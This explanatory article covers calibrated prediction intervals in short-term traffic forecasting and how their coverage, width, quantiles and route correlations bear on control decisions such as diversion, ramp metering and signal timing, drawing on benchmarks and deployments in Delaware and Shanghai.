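# Calibrated uncertainty in urban traffic forecasts and their use in traffic control

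## What a traffic forecast is and what a prediction interval claims

A short-term traffic forecast estimates the speed, flow or travel time on a road between a few minutes and an hour ahead. Road authorities use these forecasts to tell drivers their travel times, to warn control-room staff of a jam before it forms and, in a few places, to retime traffic signals. Most deep learning models for traffic still return a single number for each place and time, according to *CoReFlow* (2026), which proposes an alternative. *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of forecasting methods (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), calls this a point forecast. An example is 54 mph at one sensor at 8:00. A probabilistic forecast describes how likely the various outcomes are. A prediction interval is one way to summarize it, giving a range and the probability that the real value will fall inside, such as a 90% chance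 of a speed between 48 and 60 mph, though the stated probability can be wrong.

### What the sensors measure

Flow, also called volume, is the number of vehicles passing a point in a given time. Occupancy is the share of that time during which a vehicle is over the detector, so it rises as traffic gets denser. Speed is also usually measured at a point. Travel time is measured over a stretch of road, and some authorities calculate it by detecting the same Bluetooth device at both ends.

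The main traffic sensor is the inductive loop, a coil of wire buried in the pavement. A vehicle's metal body lowers the coil's inductance, and electronics in a roadside cabinet detect the change. Validation tests in the National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025) found errors of 4.0% to 45.5% in the loops' volume counts, depending mostly on installation and upkeep. In stop-and-go traffic, two cars close together over a loop can register as one, so counts may be accurate off-peak but too low at rush hour, when forecasts matter most.

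Microwave radar measures speed directly but cannot detect stopped vehicles, and cameras watch several lanes at once but do worse in fog, rain and snow, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022). Position traces from vehicles with GPS cover streets that have no detector, but they leave gaps where traffic is thin. *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* (Velikonivtsev, Alimaskina and colleagues, 2025) presents two city datasets built from such traces. In one of them, between 5% and 25% of the speed readings are missing, depending on the time of day. The recorded volumes are too low throughout, because only vehicles with GPS are counted.

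A forecasting model works from averages, usually over five minutes, rather than from any of this directly. California's Performance Measurement System (PeMS), the source of much of the research data, collects samples every 30 seconds and combines them into five-minute values. *Graph-Partitioning-Based Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network for Large-Scale Traffic Forecasting* (2019) reports, citing the PeMS website, that about 70% of the system's roughly 18,000 stations were in good working order.

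### From the last hour to the next

With five-minute averages, an hour of traffic is twelve numbers per sensor. The forecasting task is to predict the next twelve numbers for each sensor from the recent numbers of all the sensors. Training adjusts a model's weights on months of records until its predictions come close to what happened next.

A graph neural network uses the layout of the roads to forecast traffic. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) treats each sensor as a node and links pairs of sensors that are close together by road, with stronger links for shorter distances. At each time step, the network updates a sensor's state with a weighted mix of its own reading and those of its neighbours. It learns separate weights for upstream and downstream sensors; the downstream ones matter more because queues grow backwards. A recurrent component,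 which keeps a running memory, processes past readings in order and then predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, so errors can build up. On Los Angeles freeways, the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction, was 2.77 mph for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 3.60 mph for forecasts an hour ahead.

A time series foundation model can forecast a new series without local training. Its developers train it once on a large collection of series from many fields, and a user then supplies the history of the new series as input. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines this "zero-shot" use as prediction without estimating any parameters on the target series. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) ran one such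 model, Chronos-2, on ten transport datasets. They gave it a week of history instead of an hour, which is 2,016 readings per sensor at five-minute steps. Chronos-2 has no road map and picks up the spatial pattern by comparing the series in a group with one another. It outputs 21 quantiles for each future step, a quantile being the value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. The 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% interval, so producing an interval requires no extra step.

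Neither approach is always more accurate. Forecasting an hour ahead on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, Chronos-2 had an average error of 1.95 mph, compared with 2.07 mph for Li and colleagues' graph network. On the Los Angeles data, Chronos-2's error was 4.72 mph, worse than the graph network's and worse than the 4.19 mph from a historical average, which ignores current traffic. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suspect that complex interactions between roads explain Chronos-2's poor result in Los Angeles, and that an explicit map would help.

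### An interval and its claim

Suppose that at 7:30 each weekday a model forecasts the 8:00 speed at one sensor, with a 90% prediction interval. The figures below are invented.

| Day | Interval (mph) | Observed (mph) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52–64 | 60 | yes |
| 2 | 50–63 | 55 | yes |
| 3 | 54–65 | 61 | yes |
| 4 | 51–64 | 52 | yes |
| 5 | 55–66 | 63 | yes |
| 6 | 50–62 | 58 | yes |
| 7 | 53–65 | 31 | no |
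| 8 | 52–63 | 57 | yes |
| 9 | 51–64 | 61 | yes |
| 10 | 54–66 | 59 | yes |

The nominal level is the share of outcomes the intervals are meant to contain, here 90%. Coverage is the share they actually contain, here nine of ten, or 90%. The intervals are calibrated if coverage matches the nominal level over the long run. Width is the distance from an interval's lower end to its upper end, which averages 12 mph in the table. Forecasters call narrow intervals sharp.

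The table's ten days are too few to reliably distinguish intervals that truly cover 90% of outcomes from intervals that cover only 80%. If misses are independent, 90% intervals will show exactly one miss in ten days about 39% of the time, and 80% intervals will do so about 27% of the time.

If every interval in the table were replaced with 15 to 62 mph, coverage would still be exactly 90%, because only one of the ten outcomes, the 63 mph on day 5, falls outside that range. But the width would grow from 12 mph to 47 mph, and the range would include both a jam and a clear road. An operator who would divert traffic if speeds fell below 40 mph would learn nothing from it.

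In the same example, the wide interval missed by 1 mph on a good morning, while the narrow ones missed by 22 mph on the one morning when traffic collapsed. Coverage counts each of these as one miss, so a model can reach 90% coverage on average and still fail in the conditions that call for action.

Real intervals show the same tension between coverage and width. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues also forecast how many electric car charging points would be in use in Shenzhen. The 80% intervals from a simple autoregressive model covered 84.8% of outcomes. Those from Chronos-2 covered 78.2%, slightly below the target, but were about a fifth as wide, and most users would presumably prefer them. On Bay Area freeways, Chronos-2's 80% intervals for speed covered 77.9% of outcomes and averaged 4.8 mph wide. In Los Angeles they were much wider, averaging 12.3 mph, but covered only 71.5%. These are marginal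 coverage figures, which average over all sensors, hours and horizons, so coverage at any one junction could be much better or worse.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A better model can't simply make the intervals narrow, partly because some of the uncertainty lies in the traffic itself. A driver brakes hard, a lorry sheds its load, or rain starts ten minutes early. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they usually include noise in the sensor readings. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in the model or its data, and more data or a better model can reduce it. For example, there may be too few sensors to determine what is happening between them, or a new road layout may have made the training records out of date.

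The line between randomness and ignorance depends on what data a model has, and this matters in a control room. A model with only loop data treats the surge from a stadium emptying at 9:40 as a random shock, but adding the fixture list makes the surge fairly predictable. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) points out that with complete knowledge and unlimited resources even apparent randomness might turn out to be ignorance, but dismisses this more extreme idea as of little practical value.

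A prediction interval has to cover both gaps in knowledge and variation in the traffic itself, because either can make the forecast wrong. Separating the two helps the builder decide what to do about a wide interval. If the cause is a gap in knowledge, another detector or a retrained model may help, but if the traffic itself is erratic, the only remedy is a decision that works across the range of likely outcomes.

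### Freeway data and city streets

Li and colleagues released the two datasets that dominate the research. METR-LA holds speeds from 207 loop detectors on Los Angeles County freeways, from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY holds speeds from 325 PeMS sensors in the Bay Area, from January to May 2017. Both give speeds at five-minute intervals. According to Velikonivtsev and colleagues, most studies of traffic forecasting with graph neural networks test their models only on these two datasets or on other PeMS extracts.

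So when a paper reports well-calibrated traffic intervals, they are most likely for Californian freeways, in some cases based on data from fourteen years ago. Freeways have no signals, no crossing pedestrians and few places to turn off. The sensors are also sparse, and researchers usually link them by distance because the data contain no real street network. The larger of the two city datasets from Velikonivtsev and colleagues, by contrast, has almost 100,000 road segments, and many standard models need too much computation to run at that size. *OSM+* (2025), another collection of city data, also criticises the older sets for leaning towards uniform highway conditions, while city traffic varies more and has few sensors for its number of junctions.

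The Chronos-2 benchmark includes little urban data, and the results on it are mixed. The model's 80% intervals covered 79.8% of outcomes for city speeds in South Korea, but only 63.4% for taxi speeds in Shenzhen. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues attribute the shortfall to frequent zero readings. Good coverage on METR-LA or PEMS-BAY is a reason to try a method in a city, but it is little evidence that its coverage will hold there.

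### Three degrees of use

The harm from a wrong interval depends on who acts on it. The least harmful use is to inform travellers, through a predicted arrival time or a message sign. A driver can ignore the information, and one who follows a bad forecast loses some minutes, though many drivers following the same bad advice can fill a side road.

The next degree is advice to operators, who can still notice when a forecast looks absurd. *Predictive Analytics for Traffic Management Systems* (Shah, Pecheux and colleagues, 2024) explains that predictions reach a traffic control room through decision support tools, some of which simulate the likely result of a measure before anyone orders it. Its case studies include Maryland prototypes that predict queues and how long crews will need to clear an incident. Texas has tried out machine-learned travel time predictions on corridors in Austin and El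 Paso (USDOT, *Field Testing Conducted Along Corridors in Austin and El Paso*, 2025).

At the third degree, the system changes the signals itself. Many "intelligent" signals don't qualify because they only react to traffic already present. For example, the scheme in Beijing's Tongzhou district sets its timings from live camera and detector data, according to the summary in *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

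Delaware uses forecasts to control traffic signals. DelDOT's *Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Integrated Transportation Management System (AI-ITMS) Final Report 2023* (2024) describes software that predicts traffic up to 60 minutes ahead. Along the US 13 corridor, the software uses predicted demand to choose which direction gets more green time, calculates a cycle length from detector data, and picks a matching plan from those already stored. Choosing from stored plans limits the damage a bad forecast can do. Staff can also switch the signals to the older control system, a fixed timetable or manual control.

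At one freeway detector, a model's average error in predicted volume was 4.6% at five minutes and 11.9% at an hour. At an hour, assuming no change in traffic gave an error of 23.6%, and using a historical average gave 16.4%. When a tenth of the input data was corrupted, the model's error at five minutes rose to 32%, nearly three times the error of the no-change assumption on clean data at that horizon. A version trained on imperfect data had an error of only 5.7%. These figures are all average errors of single-number forecasts, so an operator who knows that the average error at an hour is about 12% still doesn't know whether tonight's forecast could be off by 40%.

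DelDOT tried the AI-TOMS signal software on three groups of signals in summer 2023 and saw steadier travel times on one segment, but judged the sample too small for firm conclusions. Incident alerts from the same system go to selected control-room staff first. The FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Integrated Transportation Management System* reports that DelDOT plans to pass them to the public "as confidence in AI-TOMS grows", and the system is meant to act on its own eventually. Calibrated intervals would give DelDOT a basis for that confidence other than impressions.

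Shanghai's deployment is far larger. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the traffic police were running an AI system at more than 1,200 junctions, 15 main road sections and five core areas, where average speeds had risen by 4.1%, 14.3% and 12% respectively. The system diagnoses why a junction jams and proposes signal timings, and the current version can also suggest new lane layouts. In one area it holds traffic back at upstream signals so that queues at the downstream junction don't spill over. An earlier account, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025), mentions a simulation module for testing measures beforehand. Xinhua says that the system anticipates peaks, but not how far ahead, by what method or with what stated uncertainty.

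The gains are hard to interpret because Xinhua gives no comparison with similar junctions that the system did not control. New lanes, extra policing or a change in demand could explain some or all of them. The figures also don't show whether forecasting contributed anything beyond a quick reaction to live data. In January, with only 360 junctions connected, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reported a 12.9% rise in speed, about three times the figure later reported for 1,200 junctions. Perhaps the police started with the worst junctions, which had the most to gain and might have improved somewhat anyway, or the measurement method changed.

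The January account also reports 96.7% accuracy for the system's congestion alerts, but doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all periods classified correctly, and congestion is present 3.3% of the time, a system that never raised an alert would also be 96.7% accurate.

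## Choosing the interval that a traffic decision needs

Suppose a queue is forecast to reach 30 vehicles, and the road has room for 45 before the queue blocks the junction behind it (spillback). The actual queue will rarely be exactly 30, so an operator deciding whether to divert traffic needs to know the chance that it exceeds 45. The forecast of 30 alone doesn't provide that chance, which could be one in a thousand or one in ten.

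Other decisions depend on other parts of the uncertainty. An ambulance dispatcher needs only an upper bound on travel time. An evacuation planner needs the probability that every road on the way out will stay open at the same time. A forecaster can work out from the decision which kind of uncertainty statement to provide, and often the exact probability level.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have used a simple rule for such choices since the 1960s. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, describes it using four outcomes. Taking precautions costs C whether or not the bad event happens, so a correct warning and a false alarm cost the same. Taking no precautions costs L if the event happens and zero if it doesn't.

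Let p be the probability of the event. Acting costs C for certain, while not acting costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L.

Suppose a diversion adds 200 vehicle-minutes of delay and prevents a spillback that would add 4,000, where a vehicle-minute is one vehicle delayed by one minute. (These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below that name no source.) The threshold is 200 / 4,000, or 5%. At a spillback probability of 8%, the expected delay without a diversion is 320 vehicle-minutes, so the operator should divert. At 3% it is only 120, so the operator should not.

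Near the threshold, about 19 in 20 diversions made under this rule will be unnecessary. The rule is still right, because 20 diversions add 4,000 vehicle-minutes of delay, the same as the one spillback they prevent would add.

Agencies seldom know L precisely. If L is between 2,000 and 8,000 vehicle-minutes, the threshold is between 2.5% and 10%, and the choice is in doubt only when the forecast probability falls within that range.

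The table shows the rule applied to three queue forecasts, all with a mean of 30 vehicles. The standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

| Forecast of the queue | Chance of more than 45 vehicles | Average cost of not diverting (vehicle-minutes) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 5 | 0.13% | 5 | Don't divert |
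| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 10 | 6.7% | 267 | Divert |
| 25 vehicles (90% chance) or 75 vehicles (10% chance) | 10% | 400 | Divert |

An operator who saw only the mean would have to treat all three forecasts alike. The last one is bimodal, meaning it has two separate likely values, and its mean of 30 is a queue length that will not occur.

The same arithmetic shows how accurate warnings must be to be useful. Suppose spillback threatens in 3% of rush hours. Never diverting costs an average of 120 vehicle-minutes per rush hour, and always diverting costs 200. If warnings precede 80% of spillbacks and also occur in 5% of other rush hours, Stephenson's formula gives an average cost of about 39 vehicle-minutes for diverting only after a warning. To beat never diverting, the share of spillbacks that get a warning must be at least 1.7 times the share of other rush hours that get one.

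### When the threshold moves

The basic rule minimizes average cost. An authority that would accept a slightly higher average cost to avoid a very bad month should act more readily. Stephenson simulates 30 daily warnings of an event that occurs one day in 30, with C/L at one tenth. The average total loss is lowest when 8% of harmless days get a false alarm, but a high quantile of the total loss is lowest at 23%.

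False alarms can also make people less likely to respond, which is a reason to act less readily. Roulston and Smith (2004) modify the cost-loss model so that fewer people comply as false alarms mount, and find that the best threshold can then be above C/L. This matters much more for diversion messages than for signal timings, because drivers who are diverted needlessly may ignore the next sign but can't opt out of signal timings.

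Traffic forecasts refresh every few minutes, so an operator can wait for the next one before deciding. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (2020) adds this option to the cost-loss model. Suppose the probability of spillback is now 8%, and the next forecast has a one in five chance of raising it to 40% and will otherwise lower it to zero. Diverting now costs 200. If a late diversion still prevents three-quarters of the loss, waiting costs 120 on average and is the better choice, even though 8% is above the threshold for diverting. If a late diversion prevents only a quarter of the loss, waiting costs 280 on average. The operator therefore needs to know how quickly the uncertainty will shrink as well as how large it is now.

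A harder problem is that a diversion changes the queue being forecast. L stands for the loss that acting avoids, but few diversions remove the whole risk. If diverting cuts the chance of spillback from 12% to 4%, it saves 8% of 4,000, or 320 vehicle-minutes, which is more than the 200 it adds. If it cuts the chance from 8% to 4%, it saves only 160, which is less than it adds. The operator therefore needs two forecasts, one with the diversion and one without. Past records may not be enough to produce both. Where staff have always diverted traffic when a queue threatened to spill back, the data contain few spillbacks, and a model trained on them can wrongly predict that long queues are harmless.

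In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) give each possible action its own range of outcomes and require the range for the chosen action to contain the result with a stated probability, such as 90%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each action separately does not ensure this. With two actions, each range can miss on a different 10% of occasions, and an operator who chose the action whose range missed on each of those occasions would see misses 20% of the time. That is an extreme case, but a rule that picks the action with the best-looking range will tend to favor ranges that are too optimistic. They tested their method in simulations and on an email-marketing experiment, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on roads.

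### Choosing a quantile when errors cost different amounts

Many traffic decisions involve choosing an amount. For example, a signal controller must choose a queue length to plan for when it sets a green phase. Suppose each vehicle that the green fails to clear adds 9 vehicle-minutes of delay, and each vehicle's worth of unused green adds 1 vehicle-minute of delay on the side street.

Planning for one more vehicle saves 9 if the queue turns out longer than the plan, and wastes 1 if it doesn't. The extra green is worth giving as long as 9 times the chance of a longer queue exceeds 1 times the chance of a shorter one. The two balance when the chance that the plan is long enough reaches 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. In general, the best value to plan for is the quantile at

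cost of under-prediction / (cost of under-prediction + cost of over-prediction),

with both costs per unit of error. For the bell-shaped queue forecasts above, the 90% quantile is about 36 vehicles with the smaller spread and 43 with the larger.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the same result by extending the cost-loss rule to precautions that come in degrees. If the cost of protection and the loss without it both rise linearly, the best level of protection is the quantile at 1 − C/L, which is the 95% quantile for the diversion's costs. The yes-or-no rule uses the same quantile, because a spillback probability above 5% means that the 95% quantile of the queue is above 45 vehicles. An operator can therefore apply the cost-loss rule by comparing the 95% quantile with the room available.

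A single-number forecast also involves a choice of this kind. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains that the mean is the best single forecast when the penalty is squared error, and the median when it is absolute error. A traffic model trained to minimize mean absolute error therefore estimates the median, which is the right number to plan for only when predicting too high is as bad as predicting too low. In the diversion example, one of these errors is 19 times as bad as the other.

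Quantiles for very small thresholds are hard to check. If C/L is 0.1%, the decision needs the 99.9% quantile, which only one outcome in a thousand should exceed. A year of weekday rush hours at one location provides about 250 outcomes, probably with no exceedances, so they can't be used to check whether the quantile is right.

### One-sided and two-sided statements

A one-sided statement gives a single limit, such as a 95% chance that a fire engine arrives within 10 minutes. A two-sided interval gives a lower and an upper limit. Forecasters usually place the ends of a 90% interval at the 5% and 95% quantiles, so its upper end should also serve as a 95% upper bound. But an interval can contain 90% of outcomes and still have more than 5% fall above it, if fewer than 5% fall below.

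Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of 6 to 10 minutes for a trip, and 900 of 1,000 such trips fall within it, so coverage is exactly 90%. The other 100 should split evenly, with 50 faster than 6 minutes and 50 slower than 10. If instead 10 are faster and 90 are slower, coverage is still 90%, but a dispatcher who treats 10 minutes as a 95% upper bound will see 90 late arrivals instead of the expected 50. The same error in a queue forecast would lead an operator to accept a 9% risk of spillback, believing it was 5%. At 9%, not diverting traffic loses 360 vehicle-minutes on average, compared with 200 for diverting it.

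Common practice allows this error. Petelin, Rožanec and Papa (2024), in *Traffic Forecasting with Uncertainty*, produced 90% intervals for vehicle counts from loop detectors. Their coverage measure counts misses above and below the interval together, and their correction for poor coverage moves both ends by the same margin. If most misses were above the original interval, most may well be above the corrected one too, even when its total coverage is right. Travel times are prone to this because a trip can take far longer than usual but not far less. A builder whose users depend on the upper end should count the misses above it separately.

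When the concern is delay, the lower end of the interval matters for a speed forecast and the upper end for a travel-time forecast. On a single stretch of road, dividing the length by the 5% quantile of speed gives the 95% quantile of travel time. Dividing by the mean speed does not generally give the mean travel time. If the speed on a one-mile road is equally likely to be 60 or 20 mph, the mean speed of 40 mph gives a trip of 1.5 minutes, but the trip takes either 1 or 3 minutes, which averages 2.

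### Matching the statement to the decision

| Decision | Statement it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Send an emergency vehicle | Upper bound on travel time for the whole trip | 95% chance of arriving within 10 minutes |
| Start ramp metering or lower a speed limit | Probability of breakdown in a stated period, with and without the measure | 12% in the next 15 minutes without metering, 4% with it |
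| Divert traffic to prevent spillback | Upper bound on the longest queue in the period | 95% chance that the queue stays below 45 vehicles |
| Set the length of a green phase | Quantile of the queue, set by the two costs of error | 90% quantile of 43 vehicles |
| Tell drivers how long a trip will take | Two-sided interval for travel time | 90% chance of 22 to 31 minutes |
| Choose between routes | Joint forecast of travel times on all the links involved | 70% chance that route A is faster |
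| Plan an evacuation | Joint statement over every link on the way out | 90% chance that all five links stay open for an hour |

Ramp metering uses signals on a freeway's entry ramps to limit the rate at which vehicles enter. It is meant to prevent breakdown, the sudden fall from free flow to congestion. A speed interval is a poor guide to metering decisions. If the speed will be either 65 or 15 mph, a wide interval covers both outcomes without distinguishing them, and a narrow one around 65 leaves out the breakdown.

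Engineers can estimate the probability of breakdown directly. *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow* (2015) estimated it from breakdowns on 56 days at an on-ramp bottleneck and 89 days at an off-ramp bottleneck, and found that it rose with flow at both. According to *Probabilistic Description of Traffic Breakdowns*, breakdowns at ramp merges occur at random over a wide range of volumes, so no single flow separates safe from unsafe traffic. The estimate also has to be local, and *A Novel Data-driven Algorithm for the Automated Detection of Unexpectedly High Traffic* (2019) fits a separate probability curve for each location.

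Such a curve suits ramp metering because it relates the risk to flow, which the meter controls. An operator can read off the risk at the current flow and at the lower flow that metering would produce. This assumes that a flow reduced by metering behaves like the same flow arising naturally, which the operator should check.

A breakdown probability means little without the period it covers. If five-minute intervals are independent, a 2% chance of breakdown in each one gives a chance of about 6% over 15 minutes and 22% over an hour. A queue bound also has to cover the longest queue in the period, because a queue that averages 40 vehicles over five minutes can peak at 50 and block the junction.

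### Why 90% on each link is not 90% on the route

Most models forecast each link, a stretch of road between two points, separately. Suppose a route has five links, and the travel time on each is normally distributed with a mean of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of half a minute. The 90% upper bound on each link is then 2.64 minutes. The implications of these bounds for the whole route depend on the question being asked and on the correlation between links, which is 0 if their delays are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

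| Correlation between links | All five links within their own bounds | Route total within the sum of the bounds (13.2 minutes) | Route total within a 90% bound that assumes independence (11.4 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 93% | 74% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 72% |

If the links are independent, the chance that all five stay within their bounds is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An evacuation planner who assumed 90% for the whole route would greatly overestimate that chance. The total travel time almost never reaches 13.2 minutes, the sum of the five bounds, because five independent links are rarely all slow at once. An ambulance service that relied on this sum would rule out routes that were fast enough.

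With strong correlation, the sum of the bounds is nearly right, but assuming independence gives a bound that is too low: 11.4 minutes, which the real total exceeds about a quarter of the time. If the correlation is unknown, a planner can still guarantee at least a 90% chance that all five links stay within their bounds by using a 98% bound on each, because the five 2% chances of a miss add up to at most 10%. This raises the bound for each link from 2.64 to 3.03 minutes.

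Assuming that travel times on a route's segments are independent can make the route's prediction intervals much too narrow. Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability*, studied 16 sensors along 8.26 miles of Interstate 55 in Chicago, using data from Wednesday afternoons in 2019. Travel times on adjacent segments had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. When they combined the segments as if they were independent, nominal 90% intervals for the route were 9 to 10 minutes wide and covered only 34% to 37% of outcomes. A method that modeled the correlation by simulation produced intervals 26 minutes wide that covered 91%.

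Sokolov and Soyer say that assuming independence understates the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a factor of about 2.7. Their interval widths suggest that 2.7 is closer to the error in the standard deviation. If the variance were too small by that factor, coverage would still be near 68% with a bell-shaped distribution.

Their own model covered 95.4% with intervals 31.5 minutes wide, though they chose its settings by checking calibration on the same data. A single distribution fitted directly to whole-route times covered 93.1% with intervals 26.4 minutes wide. This approach is hard to beat on a fixed corridor with its own travel time records, but a dispatcher whose routes change with every call needs a method that combines travel times from individual links.

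On city streets, signals can instead make travel times on successive segments negatively correlated. *Efficiency of ETA Prediction* (2021) points out that a driver stopped by a red light on one segment may then meet a green on the next. Assuming independence would then make the route's interval too wide. Correlations measured on freeways are therefore a poor substitute for ones measured locally.

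When choosing between routes, the bounds on all the candidates should hold at the same time. In *Joint upper-bound coverage and route-choice utility*, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that separate 90% bounds on three candidate routes in Beijing and Chengdu all held together only 74% to 83% of the time.

### When an interval is enough

A prediction set is any collection of outcomes with a stated probability of containing the real one. For a number, the set is usually a prediction interval. Decision theorists have recently asked when someone who knows only a prediction set can still choose well, and the answer depends on whether that person wants a guarantee or a low average loss.

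Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that a prediction set can be all a user needs to get the best result that can be promised with, say, 90% probability. In finance, this goal is known as value at risk. An ambulance service that aims to reach 90% of calls within a fixed time has roughly this goal. The best policy is to choose the action whose worst outcome in the set is least bad. They also show that if the set is designed around how the user values the outcomes, the user can decide as well with it as with the full distribution.

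The same policy can be reckless for someone who bears the consequences of every spillback. Suppose the 90% interval for the queue is 20 to 40 vehicles and spillback starts at 45. Within the interval, the worst-case loss is zero without a diversion and 200 vehicle-minutes with one, so the policy is to leave the traffic alone. But the queue has a 10% chance of falling outside the interval, so the chance of spillback could be as high as 10%.

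Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add the missing cost. The highest average loss consistent with the set's coverage is

worst loss inside the set + miss rate × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. For not diverting, this is 0 + 0.10 × 4,000, or 400 vehicle-minutes. Diverting costs 200, so the operator should divert even though the 90% interval excludes spillback. With a 97% interval that excluded spillback, not diverting would cost at most 120 on average and would be the better choice. The two costs are equal at a miss rate of 5%, which is C/L again. Wang and Dobriban tested their rule on a chest X-ray task in which severe mistakes were ten times as costly as in an earlier study, and it almost eliminated the critical ones.

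The formula requires intervals to achieve their stated coverage in the situation at hand, but most methods achieve it only on average. If 90% intervals cover just 70% of outcomes in the evening rush, the possible delay from not diverting is 1,200 vehicle-minutes, not 400. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers occasionally treat average coverage as a guarantee about an individual case.

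An interval that includes spillback creates a different problem. If it runs from 20 to 50 vehicles, both policies lead to a diversion, because the worst outcome in the interval is 4,000 vehicle-minutes of delay. Yet the chance of spillback might be only 1%, in which case leaving the traffic alone would cause an average of 40 vehicle-minutes of delay. As Hullman and colleagues note, a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so the operator needs the probability of spillback itself.

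Someone who wants the lowest average loss does best with calibrated probabilities and can act as if they were true. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that the probabilities don't have to be calibrated in every respect. For a decision with a fixed number of actions, one check per action is enough. The diversion example therefore needs two checks. Across the times when the forecast favors diverting, the average predicted probability of spillback should match how often spillback would occur without a diversion. The same should hold across the times when the forecast favors leaving traffic alone. Once the system is live, operators can directly check only the second, because diverting prevents many of the spillbacks that the first would count.

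Even a calibrated probability reflects only the model's inputs. An operator who sees a stalled lorry on camera has information that is missing from the model's loop-detector data, and Hullman and colleagues show that following the model instead of such private information can lead to a worse decision.

A control room usually makes several decisions from one forecast. It might warn drivers when the chance of spillback passes 30%, hold traffic upstream at 10% and divert it at 5%. These thresholds correspond to the 70%, 90% and 95% quantiles of queue length. A 90% interval gives only the 95% quantile, as its upper end. A forecast of the full distribution gives all three, and it stays useful if the agency changes the thresholds after revising its estimate of the harm a spillback does.

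## How uncertainty differs between locations and traffic regimes

On a quiet stretch of freeway, a 90% interval for speed can be only a few miles per hour wide and still contain the actual speed 90% of the time. Just upstream of a busy on-ramp at 7:45 on a weekday, the interval may need to span 10 to 65 mph. The physics of traffic explains most of this difference and helps predict where intervals will fail.

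### Free flow, congestion and the transition between them

Density is the number of vehicles on each mile of lane. It determines flow together with speed:

flow = density × speed.

A flow reading alone can't show whether a road is clear or jammed. A flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour can mean 30 vehicles per mile moving at 60 mph or 120 vehicles per mile crawling at 15 mph.

In free flow, extra vehicles raise the flow and barely slow anyone. Above a critical density, drivers have to brake for one another, and each extra vehicle slows the others so much that flow falls. *A Semiparametric Framework for Stochastic Fundamental Diagram Modeling* (2026) finds a critical density of about 35 vehicles per kilometre of lane (56 per mile) and a standstill at about 150 (240 per mile). The spread of likely speeds in its model shrinks as traffic nears a standstill, because speeds can't vary much when hardly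 anyone can move.

Researchers often assign regimes by speed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, call a period free flow if every five-minute speed in it is above 55 mph, congested if every one is below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. Transitions therefore include periods at a steady 40 mph as well as falls from 60 to 20 mph.

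### Capacity as a random quantity

Wu and Geistefeldt cite a series of studies that found that a freeway's capacity, the most traffic it can carry, varies even under constant external conditions. Engineers long treated a road's capacity as a fixed number, which would mean that traffic breaks down whenever demand exceeds that number and never otherwise.

*Stochastic highway capacity* (Mikolasek, 2025) examines a work zone on the Czech D5 freeway where two lanes merged into one. A detector about 100 metres before the merge recorded 52 breakdowns in 19 days. Counting each long vehicle as two cars, two of the breakdowns followed a flow of 56 cars in three minutes, and one followed a flow of 112. Only three of the 18 three-minute records with 105 cars or more came just before a breakdown. At such a merge, a few drivers who fail to take turns and come to a halt can start a jam, and this can't be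 predicted from vehicle counts.

Mikolasek therefore treats capacity as a random variable. Traffic breaks down when the flow I exceeds the capacity at that moment, so the chance of breakdown is the chance that capacity is below I. With a Weibull distribution, this is

F(I) = 1 − exp(−(I / λ)^γ),

where λ sets the general level of capacity and γ sets how steeply the risk rises with flow. For the work zone, λ was 146.4 cars per three minutes and γ was 6.75. F(I) is the risk in any one minute. If the flow stays constant for T minutes, the total risk is 1 − (1 − F(I))^T. The table applies this formula to the flows that Mikolasek reports for each level of risk.

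| Flow (cars per hour) | Risk in one minute | Risk in 15 minutes | Risk in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,052 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1,336 | 0.5% | 7% | 26% |
| 1,482 | 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 1,642 | 2% | 26% | 70% |
| 1,886 | 5% | 54% | 95% |

If 1,482 cars an hour arrived for an hour every morning, traffic would break down on about 45 mornings in 100, even though demand never changed.

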